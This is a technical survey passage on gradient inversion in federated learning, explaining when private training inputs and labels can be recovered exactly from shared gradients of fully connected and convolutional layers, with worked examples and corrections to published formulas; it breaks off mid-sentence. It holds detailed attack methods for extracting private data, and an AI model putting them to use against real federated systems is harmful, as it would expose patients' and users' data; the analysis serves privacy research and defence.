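# Recovering training data in closed form from the gradients of convolutional and fully connected layers: when recovery is unique

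## What is shared in federated training and what recovering the data means

Gradient inversion means reconstructing private training data from the gradient computed on them while training a neural network. It matters chiefly in federated learning, where many devices or institutions train one model together by sending gradients, or updates built from gradients, to a central server while keeping their data. For some networks and batches of examples, the gradient determines the data uniquely, and anyone who has the gradient can compute the data by division or by solving linear equations. For others, several different inputs produce the same gradient, so no method can identify the real one from the gradient alone.

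Which case applies affects decisions about real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the pilot ended without an extension.

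### Federated training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, using phones as the motivating example. Phones hold photographs and typed text that would improve image or language models, but their owners may not want this data in a data centre. Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into a new model for the next round.

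Two schemes differ in what the client sends back. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k computes the gradient g_k of its average loss at the weights w it has just received, and sends g_k. The server then takes one step against the weighted average of these gradients:

w_new = w − η Σ_k (n_k/n) g_k

Here η is the step size, n_k the number of examples on client k, and n the total over all clients. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes several such steps locally, recomputing the gradient each time, and returns its final weights. A client that goes through 600 examples five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps before returning its weights. McMahan and colleagues found that this extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

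The difference matters for recovery. A FedSGD client sends a gradient computed at weights the server chose and still has. The server can work out only the net change in a FedAvg client's weights, which is a sum of gradients computed at different weight settings, and it has only the first of those settings. The two schemes coincide when the client takes a single step on all its data. Work on exact recovery often assumes FedSGD. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

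"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data", which introduced federated averaging, argues that an update never contains more information than the raw data and generally contains much less. An update can still expose private data, however. If a model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. The paper considers a sum of many gradients from a convolutional network a harder target, though attacks are still possible.

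### What the server has and what it lacks

A FedSGD server has the architecture (the kinds, sizes and order of the layers), the loss function, the current weights and the client's gradient. It lacks the inputs and their labels, the correct answers the model should learn to give. Labels are easier to recover than inputs. According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022), an attacker can read labels directly from the gradient of a classifier's last layer, either for a single example or for a batch in which no two examples share a class. Many studies therefore assume the labels are known and focus on recovering the inputs.

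An attacker may also use outside knowledge, such as a collection of similar images or the rule of thumb that neighbouring pixels have similar values. This can make a reconstruction look much better, but it adds nothing to what the gradient itself determines, so the two contributions should be assessed separately.

Attacks also rest on an assumption about what the server may do. A passive server, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and only inspects what it receives. In *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020), the attacker may store and process each user's updates separately, but may not redesign the model or send out weights that misrepresent the one being trained. An active or malicious server changes the architecture or the weights to help the attack. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) plants specially chosen weights, while *Robbing the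 Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) makes small changes to the architecture. Such attacks extract more, but *TIGER* (2026) points out that clients who audit the model may notice them. An active server can also recover anything a passive one can.

### Layers and the error signal

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. If h is the layer's input, written as a list of numbers, the layer computes

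a = Wh + b

where the matrix W has one row of weights for each neuron (each output unit) and the bias b adds one constant per neuron. The result a is the pre-activation. An activation function σ then acts on each entry of a separately, and σ(a) becomes the next layer's input. Three activation functions recur in this field:

- ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.
- LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small factor such as 0.01.
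- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1.

LeakyReLU and the sigmoid are strictly increasing, so their output determines a. ReLU erases the size of every negative entry.

A convolutional layer also computes weighted sums, but it slides small blocks of weights, called kernels, across the image and reuses them at every position. It therefore has few weights for the amount of data it handles. McMahan and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits that has 1,663,370 parameters. Its first convolutional layer, with 32 kernels of 5 × 5 weights, has only 832 of them, while the large fully connected layer near the end has about 1.6 million. The gradient contains one derivative per parameter, so it is divided among the layers in the same proportions.

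The loss L is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the label; for a batch it is usually the average over the examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards, layer by layer. At each layer it produces the error signal δ = ∂L/∂a, with one entry per neuron. For a network of two layers and a single example, the whole process looks like this:

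```
forward    x  →  a₁ = W₁x + b₁  →  h₁ = σ(a₁)  →  a₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂  →  loss L
backward         δ₁ = ∂L/∂a₁    ←                 δ₂ = ∂L/∂a₂     ←  loss L
sent             δ₁xᵀ and δ₁                      δ₂h₁ᵀ and δ₂
```

The bottom row is the message to the server. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) gives the underlying identities. The derivative for the weight that connects input entry k to neuron j is δ_j times h_k, and the derivative for that neuron's bias is δ_j. The message therefore contains the private input x multiplied by an error signal, δ₁, which must be found and removed to recover x. If the layer has biases, their gradient is δ₁, so a division is enough. For a batch, the server receives only the sum of these products over all the examples.

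Error signals at neighbouring layers are related by δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ σ′(a₁), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. An attacker who has worked out δ₂ and a₁ can therefore compute δ₁, even in a network without biases.

### Searching for the data or computing them

The best-known attack ignores this structure. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random input x′ and a random label y′, compute the gradient that this dummy pair would produce, and adjust the pair to bring its gradient closer to the observed one. Their objective is

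(x̂, ŷ) = arg min over (x′, y′) of ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

where ∇W is the observed gradient, ∇W(x′, y′) the dummy pair's gradient, and (x̂, ŷ) the reconstruction. This is gradient matching. For images they let the optimiser run for 1,200 iterations, on networks with random weights. They also replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, because the method needs second derivatives. Later work changed the distance measure and added prior knowledge about images, but Valadi and colleagues judge that the core objective has stayed essentially the same.

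Closed-form recovery uses the products in the diagram as equations. It solves them for the input of the last layer and works back from there to the data, without an initial guess.

Comparisons of the methods often use two error measures. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the reconstructed and true values, so zero means an exact copy. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher is better. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.0001 corresponds to 40 dB.

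A failure of gradient matching does not show that the gradient lacked the data. The true data always reproduce the observed gradient exactly and so minimise the objective, as *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) notes, but the search may not find them. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, distinguish two possible reasons for a failure. The optimiser may be unable to solve a hard problem in reasonable time, or the gradient may be insufficient. They criticise most earlier studies for assuming that the gradient was insufficient. They also point out that gradient matching is NP-complete even for one example, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

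Experiments support them. Geiping and colleagues applied the 2019 objective to small colour images, with 16 restarts per image. The reconstructions averaged 46 dB on an untrained LeNet, a small convolutional network, but only 13 dB on a trained LeNet and 7 dB on a trained ResNet, a deeper network. Comparing only the directions of the gradients and adding a preference for smooth images raised the averages for the trained networks to 18 and 14 dB. Some of the improvement may come from the smoothness preference, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

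*R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) tested both kinds of attack on a LeNet with LeakyReLU activations. Gradient matching produced a poor image, with an MSE of 0.052, while the closed-form method reached an MSE of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient therefore contained enough information to recover the image almost exactly, even though gradient matching failed to do so.

The number format alone can make recoverable data seem unrecoverable. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, and found that the objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. In single precision, which keeps roughly seven significant digits, the attack returned a uniform picture; in double precision it recovered faint but visible structure. Nevertheless, after testing several modern architectures, they suggest that the information in the gradients limits these attacks more than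 the quality of the optimiser does, though they concede that their experiments do not establish this.

### When recovery is unique

For a fixed architecture, loss function and set of weights, let G be the map that takes a batch of labelled inputs to its gradient. Recovery of a batch is unique if every batch of the same size with the same gradient under G consists of the same inputs, in any order. The order cannot be recovered because the gradient is an average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Uniqueness is a property of a particular batch at particular weights, so the gradient can determine one image but not another in the same network.

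Recovery may not be unique even for a single neuron without a bias. Suppose the neuron has two inputs and its weight gradient, which is δ times the input, is (1, 1.5). The input could be (2, 3) with δ = 0.5, or (4, 6) with δ = 0.25. The weight gradient determines the input's direction but not its size. Uniqueness then depends on whether the known weights and the rest of the gradient determine δ.

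More computing power does not help when the training data is not uniquely determined. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, study uniqueness in a related problem, the recovery of training data from a model's final weights. They show that for a two-layer network with no activation function, the attacker's equations determine only a weighted sum of the training inputs, so no algorithm can separate the inputs. If the activation raises its input to the third power or higher, and the neurons and data meet certain conditions, the equations almost always determine the individual examples that shaped the final weights, up to order. They treat the search for those examples as a separate problem, because a unique answer can still be very hard to find.

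When closed-form recovery yields a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, the gradient determines the input, and solving the system takes little computation. An attacker can't check the result with MSE or PSNR, because both require the original data, which only the experimenter has. Diana and colleagues stress that an attacker can often judge a reconstructed photograph by eye but not a reconstructed row of a table. If recovery is unique, however, the attacker can run the candidate through the model and compute its gradient. An exact match with the observed gradient proves that the candidate is correct.

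Matching a gradient exactly requires exact numbers, but real gradients contain rounding errors and sometimes deliberate noise. The theory of inverse problems, which deals with inferring causes from their measured effects, therefore includes stability as a separate requirement. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) gives Jacques Hadamard's classical criteria: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data, which is the stability requirement. A solution always exists for an undisturbed gradient, because real data produced it, but it may be unstable even when it is unique. The book's standard example is recovering a function from its integral, where the unique answer is the derivative of the integral. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 with 1,000 waves between 0 and 1 to the integral changes that answer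 by up to 6.3, although the ripple is too small to see in a plot of the integral.

The condition number of a system of linear equations bounds how much a relative error in the measurements can grow in the solution. In Zhu and Blaschko's LeNet experiments, the equations for the first convolutional layer had a condition number of about 1,200 with LeakyReLU and about 18,000 with the sigmoid. The error of the closed-form reconstruction rose from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with LeakyReLU to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with the sigmoid, because errors made in the later layers grew on the way back to the image. Gradient matching did better on the sigmoid network, with an MSE of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸.

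## Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

When a client computes a gradient on one example, the server can usually recover the input of any fully connected layer by division. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that gradients can leak participants' data to a passive server. They proposed that participants encrypt their gradients with a scheme that lets the server add the encrypted values without reading them.

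### Dividing by the bias gradient

Let x be the layer's input. Raising the weight W_jk by a small amount ε raises neuron j's pre-activation, a_j, by ε times x_k and leaves every other neuron's pre-activation unchanged. Raising the bias b_j by ε raises a_j by ε. Both parameters affect the loss only through a_j, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_jk = δ_j x_k  and  ∂L/∂b_j = δ_j

The weight gradient is therefore the outer product δxᵀ, a table with one row per neuron and one column per input entry, in which each cell is the product of an entry of δ and an entry of x. The bias gradient is δ itself. Row j of the table is x multiplied by δ_j, so if δ_j is not zero,

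x = (row j of the weight gradient) / (entry j of the bias gradient)

Zhu and Blaschko restate this result as a theorem and credit it to Phong and colleagues. For a layer with two neurons, the input x = (2, −1, 3) and the error signal δ = (0.5, −0.2), the server receives the first two columns below and computes the third:

```
weight gradient          bias gradient     row ÷ bias gradient
( 1.0   −0.5    1.5)          0.5              (2, −1, 3)
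(−0.4    0.2   −0.6)         −0.2              (2, −1, 3)
```

The server does not need the label, the loss function or the current weights for this calculation. They all affect δ, but the division cancels it. For the same reason, the layers that follow can be of any type.

Each row gives another copy of the same input. Zhu and Blaschko suggest averaging the copies if the gradient is noisy, but one row is enough if the gradient is exact. Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020), in *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, demonstrated this with a network whose hidden layer had a single neuron. They recovered photographs and microscope images of white blood cells with an average error below 10⁻⁸ per pixel. Each cell image has 230,400 values (240 × 320 pixels in three colours), and the neuron has one weight for each value. For a batch, the same ratio gives only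 a weighted average of the inputs, as *ARES* (2026) shows.

### The condition on the bias gradient

The division fails only if every entry of δ is zero. ReLU has zero slope for negative pre-activations, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation has δ_j = 0, and its row of the weight gradient is zero. One active neuron is enough to recover the input if the later layers pass back a non-zero derivative to it. If all the neurons are inactive, the layer's gradient is zero and reveals only that the input left them inactive.

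The error signal is also zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which can happen through rounding. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, as Wang, Liang and He (2024) describe in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*. This is uncommon in ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues found that trained networks produce much smaller gradients than untrained ones, but rarely gradients of exactly zero.

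The server can check the condition because δ is part of the message. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) states that at least one neuron must have a non-zero bias gradient. Lemma 3.1 of Chen and Campbell's *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022), which gives the division formula, also requires the neuron's bias itself to be non-zero.

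The second requirement is unnecessary because the formula does not contain the value of b_j. Chen and Campbell's proof divides by the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation a_j, so it requires only that this derivative be non-zero. They bring in the bias value when they equate this derivative with the bias gradient, but the two are equal for every value of b_j because a_j always rises one for one with b_j.

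Developers often set all biases to zero at the start of training, but the bias gradient still contains the error signal. An attacker who receives this gradient therefore does not need the lemma's second, more general formula for such networks, which divides by an error signal computed from the next layer.

### A layer without a bias

If the layer has no bias, the server receives only the product δxᵀ, which determines the input up to an unknown factor, as with a single neuron. In the example, the input (4, −2, 6) with the error signal (0.25, −0.1) gives the same weight gradient, and so does (−2, 1, −3) with (−0.5, 0.2). Adding neurons does not help, because the matrix δxᵀ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

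The unknown factor does very little to protect a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1. It changes the overall brightness but leaves all the shapes intact, and the attacker can rule out a negative factor because it would make pixel values negative.

When x is a row of a table, its scale may be sensitive, but one known entry is enough to recover it. An attacker who knows that the first entry of x is 2 can divide the 1.0 in the first row of the weight gradient by 2 to get δ₁ = 0.5. Removing the bias does not hide the scale if one column always contains 1, because the derivative for that column's weight is δ_j × 1, the same as the missing bias gradient.

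The next layer can supply the factor even if the attacker knows nothing about the data. Suppose the two neurons in the example have no biases and feed, through ReLU, into a second layer with one neuron, whose weights are 1 and −0.4 and which does have a bias. The server receives a weight gradient of (0.6, 0.35) and a bias gradient of 0.5 for this second layer, and proceeds as follows:

1. It divides (0.6, 0.35) by 0.5 and obtains the second layer's input, (1.2, 0.7).
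2. Both entries are positive, so both neurons in the first layer were active and the slope of ReLU was 1 for each.
3. It multiplies the second layer's weights by that layer's error signal, 0.5, and obtains (0.5, −0.2). Because the slopes are 1, this is the first layer's error signal.
4. It divides the first row of the first layer's weight gradient, (1.0, −0.5, 1.5), by 0.5 and obtains x = (2, −1, 3).

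Other activation functions need a different slope in the second step, but the server can usually compute it from the recovered output. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) lists the formulas. For the sigmoid, the slope is h(1 − h), where h is the output.

Geiping and colleagues generalized this procedure in their Proposition 3.1 to networks in which a fully connected layer with biases is preceded only by fully connected layers, with or without biases. The gradient uniquely determines the network's input if, for each of these layers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry. The proof starts at the layer with biases, where the bias gradient gives the error signal, and repeats the steps above back to the first layer, recovering each layer's input along the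 way.

The condition needs a small correction. Geiping and colleagues state it for the layer's output after ReLU, and in their detailed proof they treat the derivatives with respect to this output and to the pre-activation as equal, which is true only for active neurons.

If both neurons in the first layer had been inactive, the derivatives with respect to their outputs would still be 0.5 and −0.2, so the proposition's condition would hold. But the activation function's slope would be zero at both neurons, which would make the first layer's whole gradient zero. The server would learn only that neither pre-activation was positive, which is true of infinitely many inputs. The proposition is correct if it requires a non-zero entry in each layer's error signal δ instead of in the derivative with respect to the layer's output.

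### Reading the label

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and its pre-activations are scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = e^(a_i) / (e^(a_1) + e^(a_2) + … )

and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Differentiating this loss gives a simple error signal:

δ_i = p_i − y_i

Here y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so δ_i is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses this difference in sign to read the label of a single example from its gradient. If a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the error signal is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). The bias gradient of the last layer equals this vector, so its one negative entry identifies the correct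 class.

If the last layer has no bias, its weight gradient is enough to identify the correct class. The gradient's row for class i is δ_i times the layer's input h. After ReLU or the sigmoid, h has no negative entries, so only the row for the correct class has negative entries.

If h has entries of both signs, the server can compare rows instead. The inner product of rows i and j is δ_i δ_j ‖h‖², which is negative only if one of the two rows belongs to the correct class. With three or more classes, only the correct class's row has a negative inner product with every other row. With two classes, each row has a negative inner product with the other, so the server needs the sign of δ itself to identify the correct class.

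Zhao and colleagues tested the rule 1,000 times on LeNets with random weights. It recovered every label for handwritten digits, small photographs in 100 categories and faces of 5,749 people, while gradient matching recovered 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1%, respectively.

The rule occasionally fails in practice. Wang, Liang and He found that it identified only 95.6% of labels on a set of flower photographs, and traced the errors to untrained networks that gave a wrong class a probability of essentially 1. Only two rows of the weight gradient are then non-zero, and each is the negative of the other, so comparing rows fails just as it does with two classes. A bias gradient would identify the correct class, because its entry is −1 for that class and 1 for the wrong one.

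Soft labels make the correct class harder to identify. Label smoothing, a common training technique, replaces the 1 for the correct class with a smaller number such as 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. If the network then gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the error signal for that class is 0.95 − 0.9 = +0.05, and its sign no longer identifies the class. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, has the same effect.

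A leaked label can reveal private information even if the input stays hidden. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model, where the label may disclose a patient's disease.

### Networks with no biases at all

Zhu and Blaschko point out that removing the bias disables the division attack, but they then recovered data from networks without biases by working from the loss of a two-class classifier. Wang, Liang and He did the same for classifiers with many classes.

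The method starts at the last layer. For any non-zero row g_r of that layer's weight gradient, h = λg_r, where λ = 1/δ_r is the only unknown. Each trial value of λ gives a candidate for h, which the known weights turn into probabilities p. The trial value also gives δ when combined with the ratios between the rows of the gradient, so the implied label is p − δ.

If the label has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the right λ must produce exactly such a label, which gives one equation per class. The entries of the implied label always sum to 1, so one equation is redundant. With three or more classes, at least two equations remain for the single unknown, and a wrong λ would have to satisfy them all. No general formula gives λ, so the server finds it with a one-dimensional numerical search and then completes the recovery by division.

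With soft labels of unknown form, the last layer's gradient may leave λ undetermined. In one example from Wang, Liang and He, every λ between −2.00 and −1.33 gave a valid label, with positive entries that summed to 1. To choose a λ, they had to make an assumption about the labels. For label smoothing, they assumed that all the wrong classes share the same value, and searched for the λ that made those entries most nearly equal.

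Recovery worked well on a four-layer fully connected network without biases. The average quality was 51 dB for 100 images with smoothed labels and 67 dB for 100 images with mixed labels.

A different kind of attack also works almost as well without the bias. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) uses a generative model to reconstruct images from gradients. When the last layer's bias gradient is missing, a small extra network estimates the missing information from the weight gradient. Average quality fell from 20.4 to 19.4 dB for small images on a LeNet, and from 14.4 to 14.3 dB for larger images on a ResNet. All of these reconstructions are approximate, so they do not show whether recovery is unique, but they give no reason to treat removing biases as a defence.

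### Raw data or internal features

The division formula recovers the input of a fully connected layer at any depth. If the layer comes first in the network, the server obtains the raw data; otherwise, it obtains the features that the earlier layers computed. Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, but many end with one. Geiping and colleagues point out that the gradient always exposes the features entering that layer, as long as the error signal is not zero.

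Recovering the features exactly does not always determine the image. Chen and Campbell tested several small convolutional networks on 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each. The final layer receives 5,400 features in one network but only 147 in another. The server can recover either set exactly, but 147 equations are too few to determine 3,072 unknown pixel values. The remaining equations have to come from the gradients of the earlier layers.

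Geiping and colleagues note that an active server could avoid this difficulty by putting a fully connected layer at the front of the network, or by choosing convolutional weights that pass the image through unchanged so that the final layer receives the image itself.

A passive server must work back from the features through the earlier layers. Qian and colleagues first compute the output of the convolutional layers by division and then search for an image that fits. *R-CONV* (2024) begins with the same division but continues analytically, using the gradients of the convolutional layers. A single division is not enough for these layers, because each weight's gradient sums contributions from many positions in the image.

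## Why a convolutional layer needs a system of equations

A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient does not recover the layer's input. But each weight's gradient gives a linear equation in the unknown pixels, and the server can recover the input if it has enough independent equations.

### How shared weights mix the patches

Suppose the input has H × H pixels and C channels (the numbers stored for each pixel, three for a colour image). The layer has F filters, each with K × K weights per channel. A filter moves across the image in steps of S pixels, called the stride. At each position it computes one output from the K²C input values it covers, which form a patch. Some layers first surround the image with P rows and columns of zeros on each side, called padding. The number of positions is then

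M = ((H + 2P − K)/S + 1)²

with the fraction rounded down. Let x_p be the patch at position p, w_f the weights of filter f and b_f its bias. The pre-activation at that position is a_f,p = w_f · x_p + b_f, and its error signal is δ_f,p. Because the same weights act at every position, the chain rule gives sums:

∂L/∂w_f = Σ_p δ_f,p x_p  and  ∂L/∂b_f = Σ_p δ_f,p

In a convolutional layer, the division formula can return a mixture of input patches instead of a single patch. For a one-dimensional example, let the input be (2, 1, 3, 5), and let the filter have two weights and stride 1. The filter covers the patches (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 5). If the error signal is (1, 2, 0), the weight gradient is 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (4, 7) and the bias gradient is 3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1.33, 2.33), which is one third of the first patch plus two thirds of the second and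 matches no patch in the input.

If the error signal is (1, 0, −1), the weight gradient is (−1, −4) and the bias gradient is 0. The server cannot divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, even though the error signal is not zero.

In a fully connected layer, the division mixes the examples of a batch in the same way. Bouros and Liavas prove that the coefficients of this mixture always sum to one, although some can be negative.

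Bouros and Liavas use these combinations to confine the inputs to a small subspace, but only for fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer, an image usually has too many patches for this to help. A 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 colour image covers 900 patches of only 27 values each, so combinations of the patches can generally produce any set of 27 values.

*Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2020) treats a convolutional layer as a fully connected one, because multiplying the input by a large matrix filled with shifted copies of the filters gives the same output. Zhu and Blaschko object that the two layers have different gradients. With six 3 × 3 filters on a 32 × 32 colour image, the matrix has 5,400 rows and 3,072 columns. A fully connected layer of that size would have a separate derivative for each of its 16.6 million entries, but the convolutional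 layer has only 162 weights, and each weight's derivative is a sum over 900 positions.

### Gradient constraints and weight constraints

Zhu and Blaschko distinguish two kinds of linear equation that the layer's input must satisfy. One kind, the gradient constraint, comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight. If the server knows the error signal, the sum above is a linear equation in the input values, with the error signal as its coefficients.

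Each weight constraint comes from one output of the layer. If the server knows that output's pre-activation a_f,p, then w_f · x_p = a_f,p − b_f is also a linear equation in the input, with the known weights as coefficients.

The server has to use the layers that follow to work out the convolutional layer's error signal and pre-activations. If the next layer is fully connected and has biases, the server can find the convolutional layer's output by division. It then computes the error signal as before and inverts the activation function to get the pre-activations.

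Both kinds of equation fit into one system:

```
( A )        ( a − b )      weight constraints
(   )  x  =  (       )
( B )        (   g   )      gradient constraints
```

x is the whole input written as a list, and g is the list of weight derivatives. The convolution matrix A contains shifted copies of the filters, and B contains shifted copies of the error signals. The bias gradient adds no equation because it is a sum of error signals and does not involve the input.

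The rank of the system is its number of independent equations. The input has H²C unknown values. If the rank equals H²C, exactly one input satisfies the system. If the rank is lower, the system is rank-deficient and infinitely many inputs satisfy it.

If the first layer's system of equations is rank-deficient, no method can uniquely recover the image from the gradient alone. Some pattern can then be added to the image without affecting any of the equations. The layer's outputs stay the same, so all later layers compute the same values and pass back the same error signals. The first layer's weight derivatives also stay the same, because the altered image still satisfies the gradient constraints. The altered image therefore has exactly the same gradient as the real one, and only outside knowledge, such as the permitted range of pixel values, could rule it out.

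In a deeper layer, rank deficiency is less conclusive, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce some of the candidate inputs.

### An example with four unknowns

Suppose the one-dimensional layer has two filters, with error signals (1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, 0), and the server knows both. The first filter gives two gradient constraints, which are too few for four unknowns. The second filter gives two more:

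```
  x₁   x₂   x₃   x₄
(  1    0   −1    0 )   =   −1     filter 1, first weight
(  0    1    0   −1 )   =   −4     filter 1, second weight
(  1    2    0    0 )   =    4     filter 2, first weight
(  0    1    2    0 )   =    7     filter 2, second weight
```

The third equation gives x₁ = 4 − 2x₂, and the first then gives x₃ = 5 − 2x₂. Substituting this into the fourth gives 10 − 3x₂ = 7, so x₂ = 1. The server then recovers (2, 1, 3, 5).

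Whether this determines the input uniquely depends on the error signals. Each one can be read as the coefficients of a quadratic: (1, 0, −1) becomes t² − 1 and (1, 2, 0) becomes t² + 2t. The matrix above is then the Sylvester matrix of the two quadratics, which is singular (has rank below four) exactly when they have a common root. The first has roots 1 and −1 and the second has roots 0 and −2, so the matrix has full rank and the input is unique.

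If the two quadratics share a root r, the equations don't determine the input uniquely, because adding the pattern (r³, r², r, 1) to the input doesn't affect them. The left side of the first equation changes by r times the first quadratic evaluated at r, which is zero, and the other three stay the same for similar reasons. *Reconstruction of signals from their autocorrelation and cross-correlation vectors* (2016) gives the general rule that the rank of a Sylvester matrix is the sum of the two polynomials' degrees minus the degree of their greatest common divisor. Two quadratics with one common root therefore give a rank of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

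If the second error signal is instead (1, 1, −2), its quadratic, t² + t − 2, has roots 1 and −2, and so shares the root 1 with the first quadratic. The pattern for r = 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1), so adding the same constant to every input value does not affect the gradient constraints. The second filter's derivatives are now −3 and −6, and the input (3, 2, 4, 6) gives the same four derivatives as (2, 1, 3, 5). The server can recognise this case because both bias gradients are zero.

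A weight constraint can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the first filter has the weights (2, −1) and no bias, so its outputs are 3, −1 and 1. The first output gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. Adding a constant c to every input value raises the left side by 2c − c = c, so c must be zero and the input is unique again.

This depends on the filter's weights not summing to zero. A filter with weights (1, −1) computes the differences between neighbouring values, which are the same for (2, 1, 3, 5) and (3, 2, 4, 6). If the weights of both filters sum to zero, the two inputs produce the same outputs and gradients, so no method can use the gradient to tell them apart.

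With both kinds of constraint, the first filter alone is enough. It gives three weight constraints and two gradient constraints. One of these five equations is redundant, which leaves four independent equations for the four unknowns.

### Counting the equations

A layer has one weight constraint for each output and one gradient constraint for each weight. The full counts are:

- MF weight constraints, because each of the F filters has M outputs.
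- K²CF gradient constraints, because each of the F filters has K²C weights.

Unique recovery from these equations requires MF + K²CF to be at least H²C.

*R-CONV* and its 2025 extension by Eltaras and colleagues give different formulas, which leave the number of positions per side unsquared in the first count and omit the number of channels from the second. These are probably slips, because both papers correctly describe the counts in words as the number of outputs and the number of weights.

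The difference can reverse a risk assessment. For six 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 on a 32 × 32 colour image, the printed formulas give 180 + 54 = 234 equations for 3,072 unknowns, so the layer appears safe. The correct count is 5,400 + 162 = 5,562 equations, and Chen and Campbell found that the system for such a layer has full rank.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, because some may be redundant. *Distributed Layer-Partitioned Training for Privacy-Preserved Deep Learning* (2019) considers recovery from a layer's output alone. It correctly compares the number of outputs with the number of inputs, but asserts that the nature of convolution makes the equations independent.

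A convolutional layer can have more outputs than unknowns and still not determine its input. For example, two 3 × 3 filters on a 32 × 32 greyscale image give 1,800 outputs for 1,024 unknowns. But applying the second filter to the first one's output gives the same 28 × 28 result as applying them in the opposite order, and these 784 identities leave at most 1,016 independent equations. The gradient constraints have to supply at least eight more.

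Weight constraints and gradient constraints also overlap. For any two filters f and g,

w_g · ∂L/∂w_f = Σ_p δ_f,p (a_g,p − b_g)

The left side combines gradient constraints of filter f, and the right side combines weight constraints of filter g. Both combinations give the same equation in x, so each pair of filters makes one equation redundant. Pairs with f = g count too, which explains the redundant equation in the one-filter example, where 2 × (−1) − 1 × (−4) and 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 both equal 2. F filters form F² pairs, so the system generally has at most MF + K²CF − F² independent equations.

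Chen and Campbell computed the rank for layers in several small convolutional networks, and this formula gives the exact shortfall in all eight rank-deficient cases. The table shows the first layers of three of these networks, each applied to a 32 × 32 colour image with 3,072 unknowns.

| First layer | Weight constraints | Gradient constraints | Redundant pairs | Rank | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
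| Six 3 × 3 filters, stride 1 | 5,400 | 162 | 36 | 3,072 | 0 |
| Six 4 × 4 filters, stride 2 | 1,350 | 288 | 36 | 1,602 | 1,470 |
| One 3 × 3 filter, stride 1 | 900 | 27 | 1 | 926 | 2,146 |

Weight constraints outnumber gradient constraints when M is larger than K²C. This is typical of early layers, which have many positions and few channels. In the table's first row, for example, M is 900 and K²C is 27. Later layers often have more gradient constraints than weight constraints. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 positions and 128 input channels has 18 times as many.

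This largely settles a disagreement in the literature. *R-CONV* criticises Zhu and Blaschko for reporting that convolutional layers have few valid gradient constraints. Zhu and Blaschko were comparing these layers with fully connected ones, and they said that weight constraints dominate in the layers nearest the data. They are correct on both points, and *R-CONV* is right that gradient constraints can matter more in later layers.

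### Using gradient constraints alone

Gradient constraints have a convenient structure. The derivative for a weight in the red channel involves only red pixel values, so the equations split into a separate system for each channel. Each system has K²F equations and H² unknowns. Recovery from gradient constraints alone therefore requires

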